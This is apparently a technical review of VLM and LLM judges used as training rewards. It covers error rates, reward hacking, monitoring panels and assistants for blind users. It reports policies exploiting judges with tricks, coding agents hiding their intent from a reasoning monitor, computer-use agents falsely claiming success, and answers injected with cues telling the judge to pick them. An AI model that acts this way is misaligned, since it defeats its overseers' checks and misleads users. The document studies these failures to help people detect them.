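The earlier paper *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found that false acceptances usually harm learning more than false rejections do. It proposes a high threshold for granting the reward, set using known successes so that a chosen share of real successes will pass. It also gives the policy the reward for an instruction only once, so the policy can't keep collecting points from the same mistake.

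A strict judge works best when new attempts are easy to produce. Guo and colleagues could replace a wrongly rejected success by generating another artificial attempt. On a real robot, every attempt takes time, and rejecting rare successes can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training lasted 6,000 time steps, or about 86 attempts of the maximum length. A policy that kept succeeding 5% of the time would succeed about four times in that period. A judge that rejects 85% of successes, as in the nut task after Demo2Reward, would have a roughly even chance of rejecting all four.

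False rejections also harm training when they follow a pattern. If the judge rejects every attempt that opens the drawer from the left, the policy may abandon a good method. The developer should choose the threshold using labelled attempts by the current policy, check which successes it excludes, and consider relaxing it as successes become more common. A progress reward can also help a policy that rarely succeeds, because it scores a near miss higher than an attempt that achieved nothing.

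### Do judges follow what the actions did?

A robot can make the right movements and still fail, for instance if the key isn't where its gripper closes. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice such failures. Its benchmark, GridWM-Judge, uses simple grid worlds with objects, doors and hazards. Software records a successful attempt, changes one detail of the world so that the same actions will fail, and replays them. The simulator determines whether each attempt succeeded, so the labels don't depend on human judgment.

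A judge passes a pair if it accepts the success and rejects the matching failure. On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 passed 32.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 8.8%, while coin flips would pass 25%. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91.7% of failures but accepted only 25.0% of successes, while GPT-5.4 rejected 50.0% of failures and accepted 75.0% of successes. In another part of the benchmark, Qwen3-32B accepted every success and every matching failure when the frames came in a single image.

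This pattern differs from the leniency in the robot studies, so a developer shouldn't assume that every judge errs towards acceptance. The format of the frames can also change the verdict. GPT-4o accepted 28% of successes when the frames formed a single image and 78% when they came as separate images, though Zhang and colleagues caution that the prompt wording and run conditions also differed.

They also had models predict the next image after an action. Accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 28.2%. *GridWM-Judge*, an earlier abstract from the project, describes the task as having four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. Hiding or shuffling the actions changed accuracy by at most 6.8 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. The models therefore gave little sign of tracking what the actions did. This doesn't prove that they ignored the actions, because a model already near chance has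 little accuracy to lose.

A further experiment suggests that much of the difficulty comes from reading the images. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 passed 46.9% when given images and 76.5% when given the state of the world directly. If a robot's sensors record whether the drawer has moved, giving the judge that reading may help more than extra frames. However, the grid worlds look nothing like camera footage, so the percentages don't apply to real robots.

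### Judges of computer-use agents

Computer-use agents are models that operate websites and other software by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Judging them resembles judging robots, except that the record usually includes the agent's own account of what it did. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 attempts on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. More than half of the attempts (57%) had failed.

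The 27 judges tested all tended to accept failed attempts as successes. They typically accepted an agent's incorrect statement that the task was complete, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. Explanations have a similar effect on judges of visual answers. On 284 especially difficult attempts, the best judge was less than 70% accurate and the average was 52%. Annotators had disagreed on most of these attempts, so the figures understate how well judges do on ordinary ones.

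The labelling rule also counted a correct answer as a failure unless the agent had obtained or verified it through the software, and the judges' prompt contained the same rule. This is sensible for a reward, because rewarding lucky guesses would not train a policy to check its answers.

Sun and colleagues trained two open judges, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on about 100,000 judgments, and the training targeted false claims of success. On the difficult attempts, these judges came closest to the accuracy of the best commercial judges, and they cost between a thirtieth and a sixtieth as much.

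Human labels in this field also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts that human annotators had marked as successful in AgentRewardBench and found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. A judge that correctly rejected such an attempt would lose points on that benchmark, and a judge trained on the labels would learn to accept the mistake.

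## Watching a training run with second judges, panels and human checks

Once training starts, the developer should regularly compare the reward with a more trusted measure, such as scores from a stronger judge or labels from people. This second measure must never contribute to the reward.

### Comparing the reward with a second measure

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained text models to answer medical and science questions. One judge checked each answer against a list of criteria and supplied the reward. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked each model's answers to 300 test questions against the same kind of list, but its verdicts did not affect the reward.

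With the weak GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members rejected. This rate focuses on what training is reinforcing. On medical questions, it grew from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, followed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450.

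A panel that uses the same criteria as the training judge can't detect a flaw in the criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with the stronger judge, judges without the criteria preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The second measure should therefore also use a different question. If the reward for an image generator is the probability of "yes", the second judge could compare each new picture with the starting model's picture for the same prompt. A judge with extra tools, such as text-recognition software, is another option.

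A second judge can be fooled too, and this is more likely if its score is added to the reward. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a monitor that read coding agents' reasoning and was good at detecting hacking. When researchers made the monitor part of the reward, the agents learned to hide their intent and kept hacking.

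Checkpoints need to be frequent, because quality can collapse quickly. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments by Wang and colleagues, pictures became severely oversaturated around step 160 while the reward from a preference model kept rising. *CoRe*, a study of video generators (not the query-rewriting study mentioned earlier), found blurring from about step 15 and collapse by step 100 when nothing constrained the generator.

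### Choosing outputs for people to check

People should check two separate samples. One contains outputs with high rewards, especially those the second judge rejects, because these are likely to include successful exploits. The other is a random sample of the policy's outputs, for estimating the judge's error rates. Mixing the two would make the judge look worse than it is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises choosing the human-labelled items at random and keeping them apart from the data used to tune the judge.

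In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a panel of text judges checked product labels written by software. An expert then reviewed all 1,416 labels that the panel disputed and 400 of the 11,310 that it accepted. Of those 400, the expert overturned none of the 100 on which the judges were unanimous and 12 of the 300 on which at least one had dissented. The check of accepted labels was needed to estimate how many errors remained. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) adds that people should check more outputs of the types for which the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

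*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) combined several of these precautions with VLM rewards. The policy writes code for animations, such as a ball leaving a ramp. Three VLMs voted on the reward, and a separate VLM tested the trained policy. People checked the model before training, after fine-tuning on examples and after reinforcement learning, which took about 30 hours per model. The share of animations that passed the test rose from 0% to 11.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers found no evidence of reward hacking.

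### Fixing the stopping rule beforehand

Developers should set the stopping rule before the run starts, because a bad result is easy to explain away while the reward is still rising. The rule should specify the measure, how much it must change, how many checkpoints the change must last, and what happens next, such as going back to the last checkpoint before the change.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a fixed definition of this kind to mark when a text policy began to exploit its judge. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 mathematics problems twice. The researchers counted wrong answers that the judge accepted and that consisted mainly of a known trick, such as a lone "{". Exploitation had begun if the share for any one trick was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two consecutive checks. The researchers used this definition to analyse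 runs, but it would also work as a stopping rule. Requiring two checks guards against chance variation, since a single estimate from 200 answers has a standard error of about 1.5 points when the true rate is 5%.

Some warning methods work without a second judge at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the policy the grading criteria, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the criteria in the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. The method requires access to the policy's probabilities and has been tried on text. Gupta and Joshi mention an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in one experiment without seeing the judge. Using such an agent to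 decide when to stop training would also require knowing how often it flags sound runs.

If the developer keeps the checkpoint that scored highest on the second measure, luck probably contributed to that score, so the chosen model needs a final check on new inputs.

### What a panel can add

Suppose three judges each make a mistake on 20% of outputs, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or all three do:

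3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If all three err on the same outputs, the panel's error stays at 20%. The error correlation ρ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they coincide, and real panels fall in between. In the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use, a correlation of 0.39 gives an error of 17.4%, so the panel loses most of its benefit.

The number of effective votes expresses the same loss for a panel of k judges:

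effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven developers. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

The table compares Kohli's results with those of three other studies. Scarinci and colleagues made 21 judges by giving seven models three prompts each. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-judge panel drawn from its five best small judges. Yang and colleagues' audit of eight text judges included panels made by asking one judge the same question several times.

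| Study and task | Panel | Error correlation | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 models | 0.39 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 models | 0.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 models | 0.33 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, preferences (RewardBench) | 9 models | 0.44 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product labels | 7 models, 3 prompts each | 0.36 | 95.0% | below the panel |
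| *SLMJury*, right or wrong | best 3 of 5 models | not given | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Yang and colleagues, tricky pairs (LLMBar) | Qwen3-1.7B, 5 votes | 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models | 48.2% | 46.3% (1 vote) |

All of these panels judged text, so the correlations may differ for VLMs judging images. In Yang and colleagues' audit, repeated votes from the MiniMax judges were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but still far from independent.

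Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect, because their errors can still be correlated. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. However, Scarinci and colleagues found that using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

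Scarinci and colleagues' panel beat all of its members, but their standard of correctness favoured the panel, because they accepted most labels without review when the panel agreed with them. Kohli's comparison favours the best single judge, because finding that judge requires the correct labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average. A panel is therefore mainly useful for avoiding a poor choice when the developer doesn't know which judge is best.

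Requiring a unanimous vote can also reduce false acceptances. If three judges each wrongly accept 20% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 20% of good ones, a unanimous vote would let through 0.8% of bad outputs with independent errors, and about 6.6% with an error correlation of 0.39. It would also reject more good outputs than a single judge, up to 49% with independent errors.

It is doubtful that discussion between judges helps. In *SLMJury*, no debate did better than its strongest member judging alone. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested seven VLM judges and found that seeing others' verdicts can mislead panel members.

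### How many labels people need to provide

To estimate a false acceptance rate a to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, people need to identify about this many failed outputs:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

Estimating a false-acceptance rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 failures. Good outputs don't count towards this total, because the judge can't falsely accept them. People therefore have to label about 1,140 random outputs if the policy fails 40% of the time, and about 4,560 if it fails 10% of the time. They can't save work by looking for failures only among the outputs the judge rejected, because that would leave out the false acceptances they want to count.

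Showing that a rate is low takes fewer labels. If the judge accepts none of 300 failures, its false acceptance rate is probably below 1%, because a judge with a rate of 1% would accept none of them only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A single false acceptance would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels per condition for its methods, but 30 failures without a false acceptance would only show that the rate is probably below 10%.

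Detecting a change also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, the developer needs about 430 failures at each of the two checkpoints. Few projects can collect that many every 25 steps. A practical division is to run the second judge at every checkpoint and collect large human-checked samples at the start, at the end and whenever the second judge's results suggest a problem.

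*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) use a small human-labelled set to estimate a judge's error rates, then allow for those errors when the judge scores a much larger set. Rearranging the earlier formula for the average reward gives the share of correct outputs, p, from the share that the judge accepts, R:

p = (R − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the judge accepts 61% of outputs, with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%, then p is 0.51 / 0.85, or 60%.

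### Why the labels must come from the current policy

That correction fails if the error rates are out of date. Suppose the policy has learned to write answers that exploit the judge, and the false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 30%. With the same 61% acceptance rate, only 0.31 / 0.65, or 48%, of the outputs are correct. A developer who still used the old labels would report 60%.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judge's original accuracy was a poor predictor of this change. One text judge was 97.9% accurate on the starting policy's answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another was less accurate, at 93.3%, but policies exploited it in one run out of three. Exploitation depended on both how often the policy produced a trick and how often the judge accepted it. The product of these two rates, which Lyu and colleagues call exposure, identified the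 first exploited trick in all 12 main runs with exploitation. The judge's false acceptance rate for each trick alone identified it in 6.

The researchers had to plant the tricks in the policy's fine-tuning data because the original policy almost never produced them, so the result doesn't show how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. It does mean a developer can start by sampling the policy, finding its recurring habits and testing the judge on those. The developer also has to repeat this check, since in several runs a trick that was less prominent at the start overtook the one that had led, usually because the judge accepted it more often.

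### Choosing a response

When the second measure shows a problem, the developer can stop or change the training in several ways.

| Response | Main cost | How it can fail | Rewards in the studies discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More human review | Checkers' time | Small samples miss rare errors, and people disagree | VLM judges |
| A panel as the reward | One query per judge for every output | Judges share errors | VLM judges and text judges |
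| Retraining the judge | New data and extra updates | The policy exploits the new judge | Learned scoring models |
| Limiting how far the policy moves | Slower learning | Some exploits need only a small change | Preference scores and object checks |

Human review gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow. For *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which trains a video generator on the verdicts of a fixed VLM, 16 people made 9,600 blind comparisons of videos from 200 prompts. A review of that size is practical after training but not at every checkpoint. People also make mistakes, and the two annotators in Wang, Wang and colleagues' study agreed on only 87% of animations.

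Software can run a panel far more often. Scarinci and colleagues paid $290.50 for 267,246 text judgments, though judging images and video usually costs more. A panel also needs human labels, and *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that every added judge uses up some of the labels available for calibrating and validating the panel. Adding a different kind of reward, such as ArtifactReward for distorted pictures, can help more than adding another judge with the same weakness.

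Retraining the judge on the policy's latest outputs deals with outdated tests, but *CoRe* shows that it isn't enough by itself. Its reward model scores unfinished videos inside the generator, and the researchers kept refitting it to the generator's current output. Without further restraints, the average of six automatic quality scores rose from 81.4 to 83.6 by step 300, then fell to 73.4 by step 750. The full method, which also ties the generator to real videos that people preferred, reached 84.1 at step 600, though stopping the simpler version at step 300 would have achieved almost the same score. *The Image as Its Own Reward* also retrains its reward model during the run, but neither study retrained a VLM judge. A developer who retrains a judge should keep the second measure unchanged, because rewards from different versions of the judge aren't comparable.

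The policy's movement is usually limited by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's output probabilities differ from the starting model's. In *GARDO* (2025), this penalty reduced reward hacking in an image generator rewarded by GenEval, an automatic check for the requested objects, but slowed learning considerably. *GARDO*'s method, which applies the penalty selectively, learned faster. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes an alternative called DDRL, which ties the generator to real data instead of the starting model and has been tested with 10,000 human evaluations.

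A policy with a small KL divergence is not necessarily safe. KL divergence adds up changes of every kind, so a flattering tone that raises the judge's score may barely affect it. A strict limit also holds back real improvements, not just exploits. Since a tighter limit nearly always lowers the reward, the developer should choose the limit by its effect on the second measure.

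## Judging assistance for blind and low-vision people

The safeguards in the previous sections depend on someone comparing outputs with the picture. Blind people who ask a VLM assistant to describe a street often cannot do this. If the assistant says the path is clear when a scooter is blocking it, they may find out only by walking into the scooter. A judge that accepts such answers during training could teach the assistant to give more of them.

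### Why users miss errors

Users can catch an error when it makes no sense. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a participant in an American Foundation for the Blind study who used an AI tool to read a medication label. The tool gave the instructions as "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", but the product was a tube of topical medication, so the user noticed the mistake. If it had been a box of tablets, a wrong dose would have sounded as plausible as the right one. Another participant discovered serious errors in an AI reading of tax forms only by checking with a person. These are second-hand anecdotes from a blog and don't show how common such errors are.

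In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues found high adoption of these models in a user survey and were particularly concerned about people who may rely on them alone. The major commercial tools neither interrupt users to warn them of urgent hazards nor indicate how reliable each answer is, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news report on a journal review.

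The footage is also difficult because people who can't see the screen often film with odd framing or motion blur. *VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected such videos and found that models could not distinguish missing information from poor filming, which led them to invent dangerous details.

### What VLMs get wrong in navigation

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs on 761 videos, 530 of which were shared online by visually impaired people. In one task, the model must warn the user without being asked. In the others, it answers questions or guides the user step by step, for example towards an object. Scores run from 0 to 100.

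| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, all types | 21.9 | 21.3 | 19.2 |
| Warnings about obstacles | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Warnings about pedestrian lights | 8.7 | 28.7 | 13.3 |
| Answering questions | 62.9 | 58.8 | 56.6 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 51.7 | 43.5 | 43.5 |

GPT-5's warning score of 18.9 combines timing and accuracy, so it is not the percentage of obstacles the model detected. But a late warning about a step can be as useless as no warning. In the guidance task, some models gave the instruction "pick it up" without including the object's location.

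GPT-5 also graded the last two tasks, including its own answers. It led Gemini by 4.1 and 8.2 points on those tasks, compared with 0.6 points on warnings. GPT-5 may be better at those tasks, and it graded against human annotations, which limits how much it could favour itself. A second grader would help to show whether favouritism widened its lead. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

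Fluent wording can also hide unsafe guidance. In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had seven small open models write navigation instructions for blind users in reconstructed scenes. The instructions had to give distances in steps and directions as clock positions, communicate risks, and tell the user not to follow a blocked route. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, met every requirement in 43.6% of cases. Molmo2-8B's instructions were closest to the reference instructions on average, but only 13.1% met every requirement. A judge that rewarded familiar phrasing would therefore favour a much less reliable model.

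Asking a model the same question again may not expose an error. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, repeated each question 100 times with models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the chairs correctly every time in scenes with four or six evenly spaced chairs, but was wrong every time in some scenes with three or five unevenly spaced ones. The models are out of date, but the result is a reason to vary the scene as well as repeat the question.

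According to the survey *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), the general image datasets that dominate training also have no categories for curbs, drop-offs or obstacles at head height. No public leaderboard exists for the visual skills that navigation requires.

### How developers train and score assistants

Current methods mostly avoid VLM judges. Zhao, Wang and Li (2025), in *LaF-GRPO*, use a language model to play the person following the instructions. The policy receives a camera image, the user's position and the next point on the route, and writes an instruction. The follower, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that cannot see the image, converts the instruction into a direction, a distance and a yes-or-no flag for whether it contains a hazard warning. Software compares these with the action derived from a reference instruction:

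r = w₁ × (same direction) + w₂ × (same distance) + w₃ × (same warning flag)

Each term in brackets is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The weights for direction and distance together exceed the weight for the warning. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, an instruction that gives the right direction and distance but leaves out a warning about a hole still scores 0.8. A warning about the wrong hazard gets full marks for the warning, because the flag only records whether there is one.

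Training also rewards the policy for following the required format and for a high METEOR score, which measures overlap with the reference wording and counts synonyms as matches. In simulated towns absent from the training data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a METEOR score of 0.526 after fine-tuning on examples and 0.535 when *LaF-GRPO* was added. Because METEOR was part of the reward, this small gain is weak evidence of safer instructions.

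#### The September 2026 on-device assistant

Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Small yet Assistive*, trained a model small enough to run offline on a phone. They first trained it on descriptions that a much larger VLM, Gemma 4, wrote for 9,646 videos. They then used GRPO, with rewards from fixed rules that compare words and don't use the image.

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| "CAUTION" in both the description and the reference | +0.40 |
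| "CAUTION" only in the reference | −0.30 |
| "CAUTION" only in the description | −0.10 |
| Direction words such as "left" or "ahead" | +0.08 each, up to +0.24 |
| At least one distance that matches the reference | +0.20 |
| Two to four sentences | +0.16 |
| More than six sentences | −0.10 |
| Hedging phrases such as "appears to be" or "I cannot" | −0.20 |
| Type of scene named in the first sentence | +0.10 |

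Penalising a missed warning more than a false one makes sense here. Rewarding direction words is riskier, because "a step on your left" earns the same points even if the step is on the right. The penalty for hedging is meant to reduce hallucination, but it also discourages the assistant from reporting that the floor isn't clearly visible.

The results fit these incentives. GRPO raised the share of descriptions that mention a direction from 51% to 88%, but a text model's rating of their accuracy barely changed, from 1.59 to 1.55 on a scale of 1 to 10. After a final round of fine-tuning on 50 selected descriptions, all of the model's descriptions mentioned a direction and a distance, but the accuracy rating was only 2.42. In the published examples, the model places most objects "approximately 1 meter" away. Only 5% of descriptions mentioned a change in level, such as a step or curb, which Choudhary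 and colleagues attribute to such scenes being rare in the training data.

Twenty sighted raters gave the model an average of 4.1 out of 5 on five demonstration videos, but Choudhary and colleagues state that it is not reliable enough for blind people to navigate independently. It also takes 27 seconds to describe one frame on a mid-range phone, in which time someone walking at one metre per second would cover 27 metres.

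#### A judge trained for this purpose

A judge that sees the scene could check facts that these rules cannot. Kim, An and colleagues (2025) trained one, VL-GUIDE-S, in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* Six blind or low-vision people first rated scene descriptions. They preferred a brief overview followed by details, with specific directions and distances rather than general warnings about cars or pedestrians. Sighted annotators then scored other descriptions on seven qualities, including safety and the accuracy of directions and distances.

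Kim and colleagues report that VL-GUIDE-S agrees with human scores better than earlier judges. However, GPT-4o mini supplied the training scores for this type of guidance, so the judge may have inherited that model's weaknesses.

### How VIABLE tests a judge

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed test of judges in this setting. It covers seven VLMs and uses three collections of short videos, each with questions and gold responses.

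| Collection | Clips | Content |
|---|---|---|
| WAD | 2,014 | Outdoor walking |
| VisAssist | 5,376 | Indoor scenes and objects |
| VIA-EgoDex | 3,205 | Hands picking up and using objects |

Only VisAssist consists of footage filmed by visually impaired people. Liu and colleagues report that WAD comes from YouTube travel videos. The VIABLE team built VIA-EgoDex by having a VLM turn recorded hand and object movements into questions and answers.

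From these clips, the team created 312,365 judgments. In 222,073 of them, the judge has to say what is wrong with an answer. Another 73,792 test for bias in pairwise choices, and 16,500 test whether verdicts are stable. The possible failures fall into 12 types:

| Area | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Entity or attribute error | Wrong object, number or state |
| Perception | Spatial error | Wrong position or direction |
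| Perception | Text or detail error | Misread text or a missed small cue |
| Perception | Omission | Important visible information left out |
| Cognition | Step error | Missing or misordered steps |
| Cognition | Unjustified inference | A guess presented as fact |
| Cognition | Contradiction | Statements that conflict with each other |
| Action | Safety violation | Risky advice or a missing warning |
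| Action | Non-actionable guidance | No clear instruction to follow |
| Action | Clarification failure | A definite answer despite an unclear image |
| Interaction | Redundancy | Irrelevant or repeated content |
| Interaction | Truncation | An answer that stops too early |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 used written definitions and examples to create faulty answers, inserting one or two failures into a gold response and leaving the rest unchanged. In one case, it removed a seating area from a description and added that the path was safe, combining an omission with a safety violation.

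Two members of the research team checked 200 of the altered answers and agreed closely (κ = 0.85). They found the intended failure in 94.8% of the answers and an unintended one in 6.8%. Even a perfect judge would therefore lose a few points, but far fewer than the tested judges lost.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which planted the failures, was also one of the seven judges. It might recognise its own edits more easily or find them more acceptable, so its results are harder to interpret than those of the other judges.

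### Naming what is wrong

The judge could name up to two failure types for each faulty answer. If an answer had only one planted failure, the verdict counted as correct when either guess matched it.

A judge that picked two of the 12 failure types at random would name the planted failure 16.7% of the time when there is one. When there are two, it would name both 1.5% of the time (1 of 66 possible pairs) and at least one 31.8% of the time (21 of 66).

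| Judge | One planted, named | Two planted, both named | Two planted, at least one named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 20.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 15.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 3.7% | 46.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0% | 3.4% | 45.7% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 23.1% | 2.8% | 42.5% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6% | 2.4% | 40.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9% | 1.2% | 28.0% |
| Two random guesses | 16.7% | 1.5% | 31.8% |

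With one planted failure, GPT-5.4 gets 43% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and Qwen3-VL-8B gets only 9% of the way. Kimi-VL-A3B does worse than guessing, perhaps because it sometimes names fewer than two types. GPT-5.4 does worst on VisAssist (49.6%), the collection filmed by visually impaired people.

These figures understate how often judges detect an error, because the error types overlap. In one example, Claude created a contradiction by changing "closes" to "opens again". A judge that labelled this a step error would have detected the problem but received no credit. When a judge provides rewards, it only needs to score the flawed answer low, whichever label it gives the error.

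The diagnosis test also omits the two rates that matter most for a reward. It doesn't report a false acceptance rate, although judges could reply that an answer had no significant failures. It can't provide a false rejection rate because it contains no sound answers. A developer could obtain both rates by adding the gold responses and counting how often the judge finds no failure.

GPT-5.4 and Claude had the most trouble with omissions, contradictions and failures to ask for a clearer picture. Omissions are especially dangerous here because the user can't tell that anything is missing, and the judge can catch them only by looking for important things in the scene that the answer never mentions.

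### Order, length and consistency

The pairwise tests are closer to what a reward requires. In the order test, the judge chose between a gold response and a version with a planted failure, once in each order. In the length test, the other answer had the same meaning as the gold response but contained 114 to 138 characters of padding. In the self-preference test, the other answer was the judge's own response to the question.

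The consistency test repeated each diagnosis three times with some randomness in the judge's output.

| Judge | Sound answer chosen in both orders | Same position chosen in both orders | Padded answer preferred | Own answer preferred | Same diagnosis three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 94.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2% | 25.3% | 4.1% | 73.3% | 90.3% |
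| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.5% | 52.8% | 30.2% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.9% | 35.5% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 41.3% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 34.8% | 30.6% | 80.3% | 70.7% | 27.8% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 32.0% | 40.6% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 54.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 22.7% | 62.7% | 19.2% | 14.8% | 84.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B were hardly better than chance, since a judge choosing at random would pick the sound answer in both orders in 25% of pairs. Both mostly chose whichever answer came second. Swapping the answers' positions would reveal this bias, but the developer would have no usable preference for more than half of the pairs.

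The length test separates length from content unusually well because the padding adds no information. Three open judges preferred the padded answer in most pairs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude rarely did. Assistants already tend to say too much. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI, a widely available assistant, often gave blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they needed. Training an assistant on rewards from one of those open judges could make this worse.

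Consistency is a poor indicator of a judge's quality. Kimi-VL-A3B gave the same diagnosis all three times in 84.7% of cases, although its diagnoses were worse than guesses. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate judge but changed its diagnosis at least once in about a third of cases.

### Does GPT-5.4 favour its own answers?

GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the gold response in 94.2% of pairs and chose the gold response in 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues present this as self-preference. That could explain the result, but so could GPT-5.4's answers usually being better than the gold responses.

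That is plausible, since some of the gold responses came from another VLM. The study did not ask people to judge which answer was better without knowing the source of each.

Comparing the judges doesn't resolve the question either, because each one compared the gold response with a different answer, its own. Kimi-VL-A3B, the weakest at diagnosis, preferred its own answer in only 14.8% of pairs. It may have correctly judged its own answers to be poor, but it also chose by position so often that the figure is hard to interpret.

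In the length test, GPT-5.4 almost never preferred padded answers, so its own answers probably didn't win just because they were longer. They may still have won because they included more details. Judges often favour such details even when the image doesn't support them, and an invented detail can be dangerous for a blind user.

The control described earlier, in which people identify the worse answer and a second judge sees the same pairs, could settle the question. Until someone runs it, the 94.2% is a reason not to let GPT-5.4 rank its own answers against other models', but it doesn't measure the size of the bias.

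### Answers that tell the judge to choose them

The last test appended a cue to a faulty answer without changing the facts in it. The cue was a request for the evaluator to select the answer, an imitation of a system instruction, a label such as "Verified" or a claim that experts had approved the answer.

In the order test, which gave the judges no cue, GPT-5.4 chose the sound answer in both orders in 65.4% of pairs, whichever answer came first in 10.8% and whichever came second in 2.9%. It chose the faulty answer in both orders in at most the remaining 20.9%, and perhaps less often, because judges could also declare a tie. The table applies the same calculation to every judge.

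| Judge | Faulty answer, no cue (at most) | Faulty answer, with cue | Sound answer, no cue | Sound answer, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 9.4% | 65.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.5% | 8.1% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.7% | 47.2% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29.6% | 53.2% | 34.9% | 17.3% |
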